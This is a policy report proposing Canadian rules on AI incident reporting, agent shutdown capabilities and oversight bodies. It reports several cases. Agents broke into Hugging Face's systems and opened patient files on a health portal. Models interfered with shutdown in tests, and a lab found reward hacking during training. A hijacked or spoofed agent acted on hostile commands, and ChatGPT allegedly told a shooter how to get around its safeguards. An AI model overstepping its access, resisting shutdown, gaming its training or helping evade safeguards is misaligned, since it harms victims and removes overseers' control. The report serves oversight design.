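The second trigger would cover the attack on Hugging Face and the files on the Australian Medicare portal without anyone having to estimate the harm. It would leave out a coding assistant that opens the wrong folder on its own user's computer. The third trigger would have covered OpenAI's discovery on July 5.

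That third trigger is a duty to report near misses. California requires a report without actual harm only when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act requires a report only when one of its four harms has occurred. A broader duty would be fairly ordinary in Canada. The cyber security statute covers an incident that "may interfere" with a vital service, OSFI asks for reports of potential impacts, and a medical device manufacturer must report a failure that would be dangerous if it happened again. An AI developer could reasonably ask for its near misses to be treated differently, but it would have to explain why.

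Failed attempts are harder to handle because an agent that probes websites for weaknesses may fail thousands of times, and a report for each failure would be useless. The privacy model suits them better, because the company records the attempts it knows about and the authority can ask for the record. If a developer had known about the searches at Library and Archives Canada, it would have had them on record under this model, even if it had decided that they did not merit a report.

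Discrimination is also hard to fit into this list, because bias in a hiring tool becomes apparent over hundreds of decisions, and no single rejection looks like an incident. If Parliament wanted to include it, the trigger would have to be a pattern, such as an audit finding that one group of applicants consistently did worse.

### Who reports, and how soon?

Bommasani and colleagues favour combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. Voluntary reports matter for agents because outsiders discovered several of the 2026 cases. DseWiki's moderators, for example, were deleting pages in June but had no obvious office to notify.

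Large deployers should also have to report incidents, because they often see a failure before the developer does. A deployer would tell the authority and the model's developer at the same time, just as the consumer product rule now requires a shop to tell the minister and its supplier. The developer could then check for the same fault among its other customers.

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues raise the possibility of excusing developers from some mandatory reporting if they test a model sufficiently before release and publish a summary. This would reward testing, but it would work badly here because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests. Any such exemption would have to exclude incidents that occur during testing.

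A 72-hour deadline is reasonable, as it matches New York's rule and the maximum in Canada's cyber security statute. When the period starts deserves as much attention as its length. Under PIPEDA, it starts when an organisation determines that a breach has occurred, so a slow investigation delays the report. Under the consumer product rule, it starts when a company becomes aware of an incident. However, Health Canada has recommended allowing up to two days to decide whether an event is an incident, according to CSCB's *CCPSA Mandatory Incident Reporting Advice During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a notice from a customs brokers' association. The two-day deadline for consumer products can therefore stretch to four days.

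A fixed deadline would be better than "as soon as feasible" because it leaves less room for dispute. Dentons describes an investigation in which the Privacy Commissioner had to analyse whether a company's report had met the "as soon as feasible" standard.

Companies will rightly object that they know very little after 72 hours. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack was wrong about both the model and the agents' aims. OSFI deals with this by requiring only a few fields in the first report. If a bank doesn't have a detail yet, it says so and gives its best estimate. It then sends updates, daily if necessary, and finally a review of what it learned. Health Canada likewise tells companies to report as a precaution without waiting for certainty, according to Kelley Drye's *Health Canada Releases Guidance for Industry on Its Reporting Obligations*.

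A first report of an incident involving an agent could be a page long. It would name the model and the affected organisation, describe the agent's tools and permissions, and state whether the agent was still running. It would also give the dates when the incident happened, when the company's systems first recorded a sign of it, and when a person recognised it.

### A health portal, day by day

Suppose a foreign developer's agent opens patients' files on a provincial health portal on day 0. The developer learns of it on day 50 and tells the federal government on day 84.

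If the rule requires a report within 72 hours of awareness, the report is due on day 53, which is 31 days sooner. Under a 15-day rule, it is due 19 days sooner. Neither rule affects the first 50 days, when the weakness in the portal stays open and patients don't know that anyone has seen their files.

A rule that also binds the portal's operator creates a second clock. With 72 hours for each party, Ottawa hears on whichever comes first:

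day 50 + 3, or the operator's discovery day + 3

The operator's duty leads to earlier reporting only if its monitoring detects the access before the developer reports it. If the operator notices odd traffic in its records on day 3, its report is due on day 6. If it notices on day 60, the developer's report has already arrived. The duty also has to cover unauthorised access of any kind, because on day 3 the operator will not know whether the traffic came from an agent, a person or a simple script.

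| Rule | Ottawa hears by | Days gained |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | Day 84 | 0 |
| 15 days from the developer's awareness | Day 65 | 19 |
| 72 hours from the developer's awareness | Day 53 | 31 |
| 72 hours from the end of a 20-day internal review | Day 73 | 11 |
| 72 hours for both, operator notices on day 3 | Day 6 | 78 |
| 72 hours for both, operator notices on day 60 | Day 53 | 31 |
| 72 hours, and the developer finds the access in a log review on day 30 | Day 33 | 51 |

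The fourth row has the same 72-hour deadline as the third but gains 20 fewer days, because the 72 hours start only once the company's lawyers and engineers agree on what happened. The last row assumes the company must review its agents' activity on outside systems, say once a month. In this example, requiring that review gains more time than shortening the deadline from 15 days to three.

Existing law would help in some cases but not others. The cyber security statute applies only to federally regulated sectors, and PIPEDA applies only to commercial activity. Provincial privacy law may require the operator to report to the province's commissioner, but the operator can't name a developer it doesn't know of. The developer's report would supply that name, and the authority could match the two reports by date and address.

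The rule should also require the developer to notify the affected organisation at the same time as the federal government, unless the police ask it to wait. Reporting to the government does not itself fix the weakness in the portal. With that notice, the operator in this example could fix the weakness on day 53 and begin working out which patients to tell.

### Who may read the reports?

Publishing a report immediately can help attackers. Security researchers found the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025, and the public learned of it in June, after Microsoft had fixed it. If a Canadian rule had required the first report to be published within 72 hours, attackers could have exploited the flaw before Microsoft fixed it.

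First reports should therefore be confidential, but keeping them secret permanently would stop others from learning from them. Bommasani and colleagues suggest letting agencies share anonymised findings with other developers and pass reports to whichever regulator knows the field. A banking supervisor, for example, will understand a failed payment better than an AI office will. The authority could publish a summary once the developer has fixed the problem or a set deadline has passed, whichever comes first.

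If Parliament used Canada's cyber security statute as a model, it would need to change the rule on sharing information with foreign governments. The statute lets federal bodies make agreements to exchange information with them, but those agreements can't cover confidential information. That restriction may be sensible for information about a Canadian pipeline's weaknesses. But most frontier model developers and the officials who supervise them are in other countries, so a Canadian office that couldn't share a report in confidence would have trouble acting on it.

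The authority should also be able to require other developers to say within days whether they have checked for the same fault, since nobody had to respond to OpenAI's public warning in July.

### What aviation can teach a few rival laboratories

ISED points to aviation as a field that persuaded people to admit mistakes. The best-known scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers who make a mistake or see a hazard can report it to NASA. Analysts remove identifying details, look for similar reports and send out warnings. The regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations they report promptly, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

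The design depends on NASA having no power to suspend a pilot's licence, so people can admit mistakes to it without giving evidence to the agency that can. ISED credits this kind of reporting with giving the industry a shared body of data, moving it from reacting to accidents towards preventing them, and improving safety. Such reporting plausibly did improve safety, but it is hard to tell by how much, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many people didn't report it.

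Aviation-style incident reporting may work less well for AI. Bommasani and colleagues observe that reporting systems work best for risks that both the reporter and the regulator want to reduce. Pilots share the regulator's interest in preventing crashes because they are on board the aircraft. A laboratory whose agent breaks into someone else's server shares that interest less strongly, because it suffers embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, while the victim has to rebuild the server.

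Anonymity is also much harder with so few companies. Removing a pilot's name from a report protects the pilot because there are many thousands of others, but readers of an anonymous report about 1,200 agents attacking a model-hosting site would still know which company was involved. Even a vaguer report could give competitors clues about a rival's unreleased model. A laboratory might reasonably prefer to report in confidence to a government office than to contribute to a pool that its rivals can read.

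An individual engineer is a closer parallel to a pilot. Several people at OpenAI saw warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, and a confidential channel for employees would have given them a second place to report their concerns. It is impossible to know whether any of them would have used it, but such a channel would cost little and would not depend on their employer's willingness to report.

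Aviation requires operators to report accidents and uses the protected voluntary scheme to collect smaller events that would otherwise go unrecorded. Canada could divide AI incidents the same way, with mandatory reporting for the three triggers above and a protected voluntary channel for everything else.

#### Protect the report or the company?

If plaintiffs can use an incident report as evidence in court, a company's lawyers will advise it to write as little as possible. Parliament could respond by making the report inadmissible in lawsuits against the company that filed it. Shielding the company from liability for the incident would be a much broader protection.

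The narrower protection, which only prevents the developer's report from being used as evidence against it, is enough. If an agent wrecked a Canadian company's servers, the company could still sue, use its own evidence and ask the court for the developer's logs. Immunity for the incident itself would encourage candour at the victim's expense, and would weaken one of the few incentives that Canadian law already gives developers to prevent such incidents.

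Either protection should end if the company reports late or leaves out something important that it knew. Companies must also face a penalty for failing to report. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines, and doctors have far less to lose from reporting than an AI company does.

### Is early notice worth the trouble?

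Duplication is the most immediate problem. If an agent at a large bank exposed customers' data, the bank might have to report to OSFI within 24 hours, report to the Communications Security Establishment once that duty is in force, send its regulator a copy of the second report, and file a third with the Privacy Commissioner. A separate AI report would add paperwork without necessarily giving anyone new information. Bommasani and colleagues warn of "reporting fatigue" from fragmented schemes. A company that has already reported elsewhere should be able to send the AI office a copy of that report, with an extra page about the model, its tools and its permissions.

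Over-reporting is a smaller danger with the three triggers above than with a general duty to report "AI incidents". Health Canada's experience with consumer products is also reassuring. It encourages precautionary reports, then sorts them by factors such as the severity of the injury and the age of the person hurt, according to the Government of Canada's *Overview of Mandatory Reporting*. Sorting requires staff, however, and Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate in the billions of dollars for the US cyber security agency to run its mandatory reporting scheme for ten years. That scheme covers critical infrastructure across a very large economy, so the Canadian cost would be far smaller, but an office should still collect reports only if it has the budget to read them.

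Stolen reports could hurt the companies that filed them and anyone else whose systems have the same flaw. As with a register, the best protection is to collect little information. The first report would be one page long, and an official could inspect the technical details of an unfixed flaw at the developer's office.

Earlier notice would have done little for Hugging Face once the attack began. It would help more in a case like the portal's, where the victim doesn't know that it is a victim and telling it a month earlier would leave the files open for a month less. It would also help the forty wholesalers more, since each would otherwise treat the shared fault as an isolated problem. These benefits are modest, but a narrow rule with short first reports would put little burden on developers. If the first two years produced mostly trivial reports, Parliament could narrow the rule further with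 better evidence than it has today.

### When the danger is the user

On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account associated with the shooter in June 2025, after automated detection and human review, but it did not tell the police. According to *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026), the company says the information it had then fell short of its threshold for a referral, and that it would refer the same account today under its revised protocol. OpenAI later found a second account and shared it with law enforcement.

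British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on September 21. The province alleges that the company ignored its own reviewers' advice to notify the RCMP and that a warning could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Engadget reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. No court has tested the allegations. Sharma (2026) writes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied the duty at the centre of the case to an AI company.

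When a company reports an agent's failure, it describes its own product to a technical office, usually without naming a customer. A duty to warn the police about a user is different because the company must judge what that person intends and give their name to officers who can search their home. A mistaken warning can send armed police to the home of someone who was writing a novel, whereas a mistaken failure report wastes a few hours of an official's time.

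Such errors would be common. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million Canadian users, ten of whom are planning an attack. A detector that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged only one innocent user in a thousand would flag about 10,000 innocent people, more than 1,000 for each attacker it caught. Real detectors may be worse. In TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says that current technology can't reliably tell a novelist or a scientist from someone planning a crime, and that a credible threat shows only in patterns over several sessions. The article also reports a law professor's warning that biased tools could flag minority groups more often. People might also stop talking to chatbots about their mental health if they thought the police might read their conversations.

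This argument is strong against reporting every flagged conversation, but weaker against a duty that starts only after trained people have read the conversation and the company has banned the account over it, as happened here. Far fewer than 10,000 names would remain by then. Therapists are the usual comparison, since the law can require them to warn potential victims, but they are licensed and trained to assess threats. An AI company's reviewers may be neither, which is a reason to set standards for them before relying on their judgment.

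The rule's effect would depend heavily on how the statute words its reporting threshold. A statute limited to imminent attacks might not have covered an account that OpenAI banned eight months before the shooting. One that covered any serious discussion of violence would refer far more people to the police than they could investigate. Even if OpenAI had reported the account promptly in June 2025, the RCMP might have had little it could lawfully do. The province may be right that a warning would have prevented the deaths, but the public evidence doesn't yet establish it.

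OpenAI currently sets the threshold and can change it at any time. Bruno objects that a private threshold "that nobody can examine" leaves the public unable to judge whether the system works. Parliament could require companies to publish their criteria and the number of accounts they refer, and could let an independent body review a sample of the cases they did not refer. Companies could include these disclosures in the safety plans that Bill C-34 would make them publish. By late September, OpenAI was in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre and CAISI was reviewing the company's practices, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. Both arrangements depend on OpenAI's continued cooperation.

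The two duties can still arise from the same conversation. The magazine Mother Jones has alleged that ChatGPT advised the shooter on how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent plans as fiction. If that is true, a safety feature failed, and other users could exploit the same failure. A developer could report the failure to an AI office without naming the user, whether or not it had called the police.

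## What would a legal requirement to be able to shut down an agent involve?

A law that only required an "off switch" would leave unclear which kind of shutdown it meant. If the payments agent is sending money to the wrong accounts, an employee could end the task, the bank could cancel the card, the software firm could close the customer's account, or the laboratory could withdraw the model from everyone who uses it. Ending the task would interrupt one batch of invoices, while withdrawing the model could interrupt thousands of unrelated businesses.

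Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, defines a kill switch as the ability to interrupt an agent's action, and says that whoever deployed the agent can stop it (RTL Today, *Debate over potential dangers*, 2026). That is true of most commercial agents, but the deployer controls only part of what keeps an agent running. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone can interrupt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies usually control these, and stopping one can leave the others running.

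### What can someone stop, and how fast?

Sorting shutdowns by how much they interrupt is more useful to a legislator. The speeds in the table are rough estimates, measured from when someone decides to stop the system.

| What stops | Who can stop it | Likely speed | What it would break | Could an official verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | User or deployer | Seconds | Half-finished work | Yes, if the deployer keeps a log that the agent can't alter |
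| An agent's credentials | Deployer, or the bank or other service that accepts them | Seconds to minutes | Everything the agent does through those accounts | Yes, because the bank or service can confirm that it now refuses the agent |
| A customer's access | Developer or software firm | Minutes | All of that customer's agents, including those working properly | Yes, by trying the account |
| A model served from the developer's computers | Developer or cloud host | Minutes to hours | Every product that depends on the model | Partly, because outsiders can test the public service but not internal copies |
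| A training run | Developer | Minutes, once the developer has found every run | Work since the last saved copy, and the release schedule | Only by inspecting the developer's records or computers |
| Downloaded copies | Each person running one | Never complete | Depends on the user | No |

The best first step is usually to revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use an account. A model can generate an instruction to pay a supplier, but money moves only when ordinary software with access to the account carries out that instruction. Revoking that access therefore works whatever the model generates next. It may not stop everything, because the agent may look for another tool or route, and the bank may still process a payment it has already received.

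The time it takes to press the button is often the smallest part of the delay. Suppose a faulty agent sends $2,000 to a wrong account every minute:

loss = $2,000 × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to stop)

If the company needs 60 minutes to notice, 30 to decide and one to revoke the credentials, it loses $182,000. A button that revoked the credentials instantly would save $2,000. Letting the employee on duty decide alone, in five minutes, would save $50,000. If the bank held every payment to a new account for two hours, it could still cancel all 91 payments. Perez recommends such delays for irreversible actions, except where waiting would be dangerous.

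### Why a developer can't recall a downloaded model

When a company uses a model on the developer's servers, every request passes through computers that the developer can switch off. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model needs only the file and a machine that can run it, so the developer cannot stop them by closing an account or refusing requests.

Cohere's openly licensed Command A+ is a Canadian example. If Cohere found a dangerous fault in the model, it could remove the download, stop serving the model and warn the customers it knows about. A business running a copy on its own premises could ignore the warning, and someone unknown to Cohere who had a copy might never see it. Some copies would also differ from the original, because users can train a model further and share the result under a new name.

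Others can stop some of these copies. A cloud host can shut down those on its own machines, a bank can refuse a payment, and the websites that distribute models can remove the files to prevent new downloads. But among the forty laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed, none was directed at those websites, and no law in force covered the servers, processors or power supply. Any duty to maintain a shutdown capability should therefore fall on whoever runs a copy, and the original developer should answer only for the copies it controls. This leaves a gap, because an open-weight model that is too dangerous to circulate can be reliably stopped only before its release.

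### Stopping halfway

Suppose the payments agent tells the bank to pay an invoice and then marks the invoice as paid. If someone halts it between the two steps, the money has gone but the invoice still looks unpaid. A clerk or the restarted agent then pays it again.

An orderly stop avoids this. The agent takes no new work, completes or reverses the current payment, and leaves a list of anything unresolved. But if an attacker has taken over the agent through a malicious invoice, completing the payment may be what the attacker wants. In that case, the company should revoke the agent's credentials immediately and use the bank's records to work out what happened. A law that required every agent to stop instantly, or every agent to finish its current step, would be wrong in one of these cases.

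Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can also cause the release that operators were trying to prevent, so trained staff shut the plant down in a set order. In a hospital, an agent that updates medication lists might stop after changing one record but before changing another, leaving a nurse unable to tell which dose was current. The hospital needs a copy of its essential records that the agent can't alter, a list of pending changes, and staff who have practised working without the agent.

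Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI shutdown, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or supplying water. The minimum would differ by sector. He finds that American continuity rules for health care, electricity and banking require emergency and recovery plans but do not require organisations to be able to provide their services without AI.

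### What companies stopped in 2026

A US government order forced the fastest large shutdown of the year. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from that model and from Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that a small group of cyber defenders was using. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline cited by Perez, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic began restoring access in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on July 1, 19 days after the order.

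OpenAI's shutdown after the Hugging Face attack took longer, from July 20 to July 29. OpenAI had to work out which prototypes, training runs and internal uses belonged to the responsible model family, whereas Anthropic had two named products to withdraw. A company can switch off a public product in hours and still need more than a week to be sure it has stopped everything related to that product.

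A "pause" can also cover only some of the work on a model. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the level of hacking ability that its policy calls "Critical". It paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but development continued.

On August 31 Anthropic disclosed two delays from earlier in the year. In February it rolled back the training of Mythos Preview to an earlier stage after finding reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without doing what the task intended. In April it froze the reinforcement learning environments for its production models. Because Anthropic announced neither delay at the time, nobody outside the company could check how quickly it acted or whether the freeze was complete.

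These cases show that laboratories can halt training and withdraw products even when doing so hurts them considerably, but not that they would do so with a rival close behind. Anthropic's policy commits it to delay development and deployment as needed in two of the three competitive situations it describes. According to Rai, in *AI firms may need mandatory 'kill switches', says Anthropic co-founder*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has said that most major laboratories can already "pull the plug", but asked whether governments should make a kill switch mandatory and let a third party verify it. Verification is the harder question, because the voluntary pauses left little for an outsider to inspect.

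#### Would the agent cooperate?

In controlled tests, some frontier models have interfered with attempts to stop them. Theorists expect this of systems that pursue goals. However, the scenarios were artificial and the models often suspected they were being tested, so how often this would happen in ordinary use is disputed. Among 1,213 recorded incidents, Perez identified only two systems that resisted being stopped.

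A shutdown law can avoid that dispute by requiring controls that work without the agent's cooperation, such as revoking its credentials from outside. An agent can also be too obedient. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The shutdown system therefore has to verify who is giving the command.

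### What do other countries' laws require?

Only seven of the forty texts in Perez's survey contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and three of those apply to an AI system in operation: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's AI law and an older South Korean law on digital services.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to build in a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. The deployer must assign people to oversee the system, and must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. But the Act doesn't define a safe state, and no public authority can order anyone to press the button. National authorities can require a company to withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, which can include disabling it, but the company may have up to 15 working days to comply. The main high-risk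 rules are still postponed, and they would not cover the payments agent.

The European Commission can also require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. This power could cover the model behind the payments agent. However, it concerns the model's availability on the market, so a withdrawal would not by itself halt a prototype inside a laboratory or a copy on someone's own computer.

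South Korea's shutdown power is faster, but companies have no firm duty to prepare for its use. Under a law older than the country's 2026 AI Basic Act, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build the means to shut down. The AI Basic Act adds a power to order an end to a violation, but only after an investigation. Because dozens of agency heads can request a shutdown, an emergency could begin with a dispute over who is in charge.

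China's rules apply mostly to public services and their content. The 2023 measures require providers of generative AI to stop illegal content, and let regulators suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. Rules on humanlike AI services, in force since July 15, 2026, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. The record-keeping requirement is worth copying, because cutting a system's power can corrupt the logs that investigators need.

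California's legislature passed a broader requirement, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it on September 29. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown", which covered training, the model itself and all derivatives that the developer controlled. Some operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability. Developers would have had to set out in advance when they would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

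The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on July 23, 2026, would go further by letting the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after a defined incident. It distinguishes between stopping a model from producing output, ending access, suspending a particular pattern of use and shutting a system down. A company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating data. The bill had not become law when Perez wrote in October.

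The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made in May 2024, are voluntary. They concern whether to delay or withhold a model's development or deployment, so they don't provide for stopping an agent that is already running.

| Text | Legal force | Must someone build the capability first? | Can an authority order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding, main rules postponed | Yes | Only through market measures such as recall |
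| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding | No | Yes, by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model |
| South Korea, older digital services law | Binding | No, only recommended | Yes, for imminent harm to life or body |
| China, generative and humanlike AI services | Binding | Not expressly | Yes, for serious cases or a refusal to correct |
| Vietnam, AI law | In force since March 2026 | Not expressly, though companies must be able to suspend or recall after a serious incident | Yes, when necessary after a serious incident |
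| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed | Yes | No |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Yes | Yes, after a defined incident |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | No | No |

None of the laws in force specifies who may authorise a restart, or on what evidence. This matters because OpenAI restarted its hacking tests only days before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### A duty that Parliament could adopt

Parliament could require companies to maintain a shutdown capability, give an authority the power to order a shutdown, or do both. Perez's study of 1,213 incidents suggests that for agents, the capability is needed more than the power to order its use. Two language models from different laboratories classified the incidents, and Perez settled many of the disputed cases. In 972 of the incidents, nothing stopped the system. In 632 of those, a stop was possible in principle but something needed to carry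 it out was missing, usually legal authority (506 cases). For agentic systems, technical means were usually missing instead (30 of 35 cases).

That evidence is thin for software agents. Most of the 30 cases involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents. The large total for legal authority also depends on a decision to count nearly all deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Still, it is sensible to start by requiring companies to build the ability to shut down their agents, because without it they couldn't comply with a shutdown order.

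The duty could apply to developers of frontier models and to businesses that supply or run agents that can move money, change important records or control equipment. The software firm that sells the payments agent to a furniture wholesaler should supply the shutdown control so that the wholesaler doesn't have to design its own, but the wholesaler should know how to use it.

Each company would name **a responsible person** who can stop a system without asking a manager, with deputies for nights and holidays. A named person might have made the same mistake as OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the hacking test continue on June 27, but would at least have had a clear duty to decide. The company should remain liable for the result. Otherwise, the employee becomes what some scholars call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame without having had real control. The law should also protect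 an employee who mistakenly stops a system in good faith.

The company would need a tested shutdown procedure and a list of every running version of a model or agent, the credentials each one uses, and the other firms whose help it would need. This list would have helped OpenAI between July 20 and July 29. For each level of shutdown, the procedure would set out the order of steps, the records to preserve and how to confirm that nothing had restarted. It would also cover restarting, which should require written reasons and approval from someone outside the team that wants the system back.

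Each level of shutdown needs its own **time limit**. As a starting point, a company could have 15 minutes to revoke an agent's credentials, one hour to suspend a customer's access and 24 hours to withdraw a served model, unless a faster or slower stop were needed to protect lives. The time should be counted from when the responsible person has enough evidence to act, and the company should also record when it received the first warning. Microsoft already asks its developers, in its 2022 internal AI standard, to describe how they would switch features off and how long the change would take to reach every endpoint.

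A company would practise shutting down its agent at least once a year, including outside office hours, and would measure how long each step took. Most drills could use a test copy so that customers did not lose service. An inspector could attend some drills, choose the scenario and ask the bank or cloud host to confirm the result, which would partly answer Clark's question about verification. For attacks that affect several companies, the government would need joint exercises. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié asked for these in testimony to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, along with planning for damaged communication lines and shutdowns of critical infrastructure.

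**A continuity plan** would set out how organisations that provide essential services would deliver the minimum without the agent, and they would practise this in their drills. Canadian organisations need such a plan even if the federal government never orders a shutdown, because the June order in Washington removed Fable 5 from Canadian users too, and no Canadian official had any say in it.

### When could the government order a stop?

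AIDA would have let a minister order some systems stopped, and a new law could include a similar power with tighter limits. An order should require evidence of serious and imminent harm. The authority should first ask the company to act, unless the delay would be dangerous. It should also choose the narrowest shutdown that would work. For example, if one customer's agents are attacking a server, the authority should not withdraw the model from other customers.

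Perez recommends that each order identify the activity to stop, give reasons, and expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is needed. It should also set the conditions for resuming and name who can certify that the company has met them. He would let authorities direct emergency orders to compute providers and model hosts, which would help when nobody can find the agent's operator. Voluntary cooperation can be fragile in such cases. A participant in the joint effort by companies against the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

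An appeal has to be quick for the company but should not keep a dangerous agent running. The AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill, would give a company 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, require an answer within five days and allow a petition to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in force during reconsideration. Canada could adopt the 48-hour and five-day limits and send the appeal to the Federal Court. The bill sets no expiry date and no conditions for resuming, so Parliament would have to add both. If an order expired after seven days unless renewed on new evidence, the government would have to justify continuing the shutdown.

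### False security

A shutdown law could make officials and the public believe that a danger is under control when it is not. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes US President Donald Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them". In July, OpenAI's agents spent three days in Hugging Face's systems even though OpenAI had the means to stop its tests.

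People may fail to use even a simple stop button. On February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a railway station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. In 340 of the AI incidents that Perez studied, there was also a way to stop the system, but nobody used it.

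Drills reduce this problem but can't remove it. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending messages or copying private files. Limiting the agent's permissions and delaying irreversible actions protect better against those harms. The objection is a good reason not to rely on shutdown alone, and to publish drill times so that people can see how long a stop really takes.

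Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that in September the UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The quotation in the article's title points to a fair worry that a switch in one country won't stop a system built in another. But this is not a strong reason to do nothing, because most agents that go wrong in Canada will have a deployer, a bank or a cloud host that could interrupt them.

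### Misuse by governments

The June withdrawal is the best evidence that a government might misuse such a power, or at least use it badly. The Commerce Department did not publish its order or disclose a specific national security finding. It cited a way of bypassing the models' safeguards, which Anthropic called narrow, already known and no worse than what other public models allowed. Outsiders could not judge who was right. The order also shut out far more people than it named.

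But the government did all this without a shutdown statute, by using export controls. Companies can therefore face shutdowns even if no such statute is passed. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments if they used a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process. A Canadian law requiring published reasons, an expiry date and a judge's involvement would be safer than an improvised order under a law written for another purpose. It would work only if Parliament also prevented ministers from using broader powers to avoid those limits.

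China's rules illustrate a different danger, which is that a power to suspend a service because of its content can easily be used to silence criticism. A Canadian order should depend on what an agent does to people, property or computer systems, and the statute should expressly exclude orders based on lawful opinions in a system's output. The statute should also give the power to one office, unlike Korea's law.

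### Harm to open research

If a law required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, nobody could lawfully release an open-weight model. University researchers who need to inspect a model's parameters would lose access to new open-weight models, and businesses would depend more heavily on a few foreign laboratories. SB 1047 avoided the most extreme version of this problem by limiting a full shutdown to derivatives under the developer's control.

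Canada should keep that limit and base the duty on the activity. A graduate student who studies a downloaded model on a disconnected computer would need no emergency procedure. If the same student gave the model a payment card and let it run on the open internet for a month, it would be reasonable to require a basic means of stopping it, but not a 24-hour rota of deputies. A university could provide one shared control for all such projects.

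Some researchers propose a stronger approach, in which AI processors would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. This could shut down downloaded copies running on those processors, but not copies on older equipment. It would also let a manufacturer or a government disable a laboratory's computers by declining to renew, which would strengthen every objection about misuse. Perez calls it only a partial answer, because someone must still decide whether to renew and on what evidence. For now, Canada would do better to require a careful risk assessment before a developer releases the weights of a frontier model, because the developer cannot stop copies from spreading after release.

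## Who would run the rules, and could they bind foreign developers?

As of December 2026, no Canadian office has a general power to register frontier models, demand a report when an agent escapes from a test, or order a developer to shut an agent down. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* largely praises Canada's AI strategy but calls enforcement the strategy's central weakness, because the government has not designated a clear oversight authority for private companies. Parliament would have to give these powers to an existing office or a new one, and most of the developers that office supervised would be in the United States.

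### The candidates

| Body | Main job | Power over AI developers | People and money | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Research on AI risks | None | $50 million expansion | Operating |
| Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission | Social media, chatbots and private-sector privacy | Binding orders and large penalties, within those subjects | $176.3 million over five years, then $29.3 million a year | About 18 months after its bill becomes law |
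| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Cyber defence and advice | None in general | Part of an agency with more than 3,000 employees | Operating |
| ISED | AI policy and support for industry | None in general | Existing department | Could start soonest |
| Sector regulators | Banks, medical devices, vehicles and so on | Strong, but only in their own sectors | Varies | Operating |

CAISI knows the technology but can't compel a company to do anything. Schwab and colleagues identified 31 bodies created specifically for AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and only four have enforcement powers, including one that exists only in a Kenyan bill. There is a case for leaving CAISI without such powers, because a laboratory may be more willing to show an unreleased model to researchers who can't fine it.

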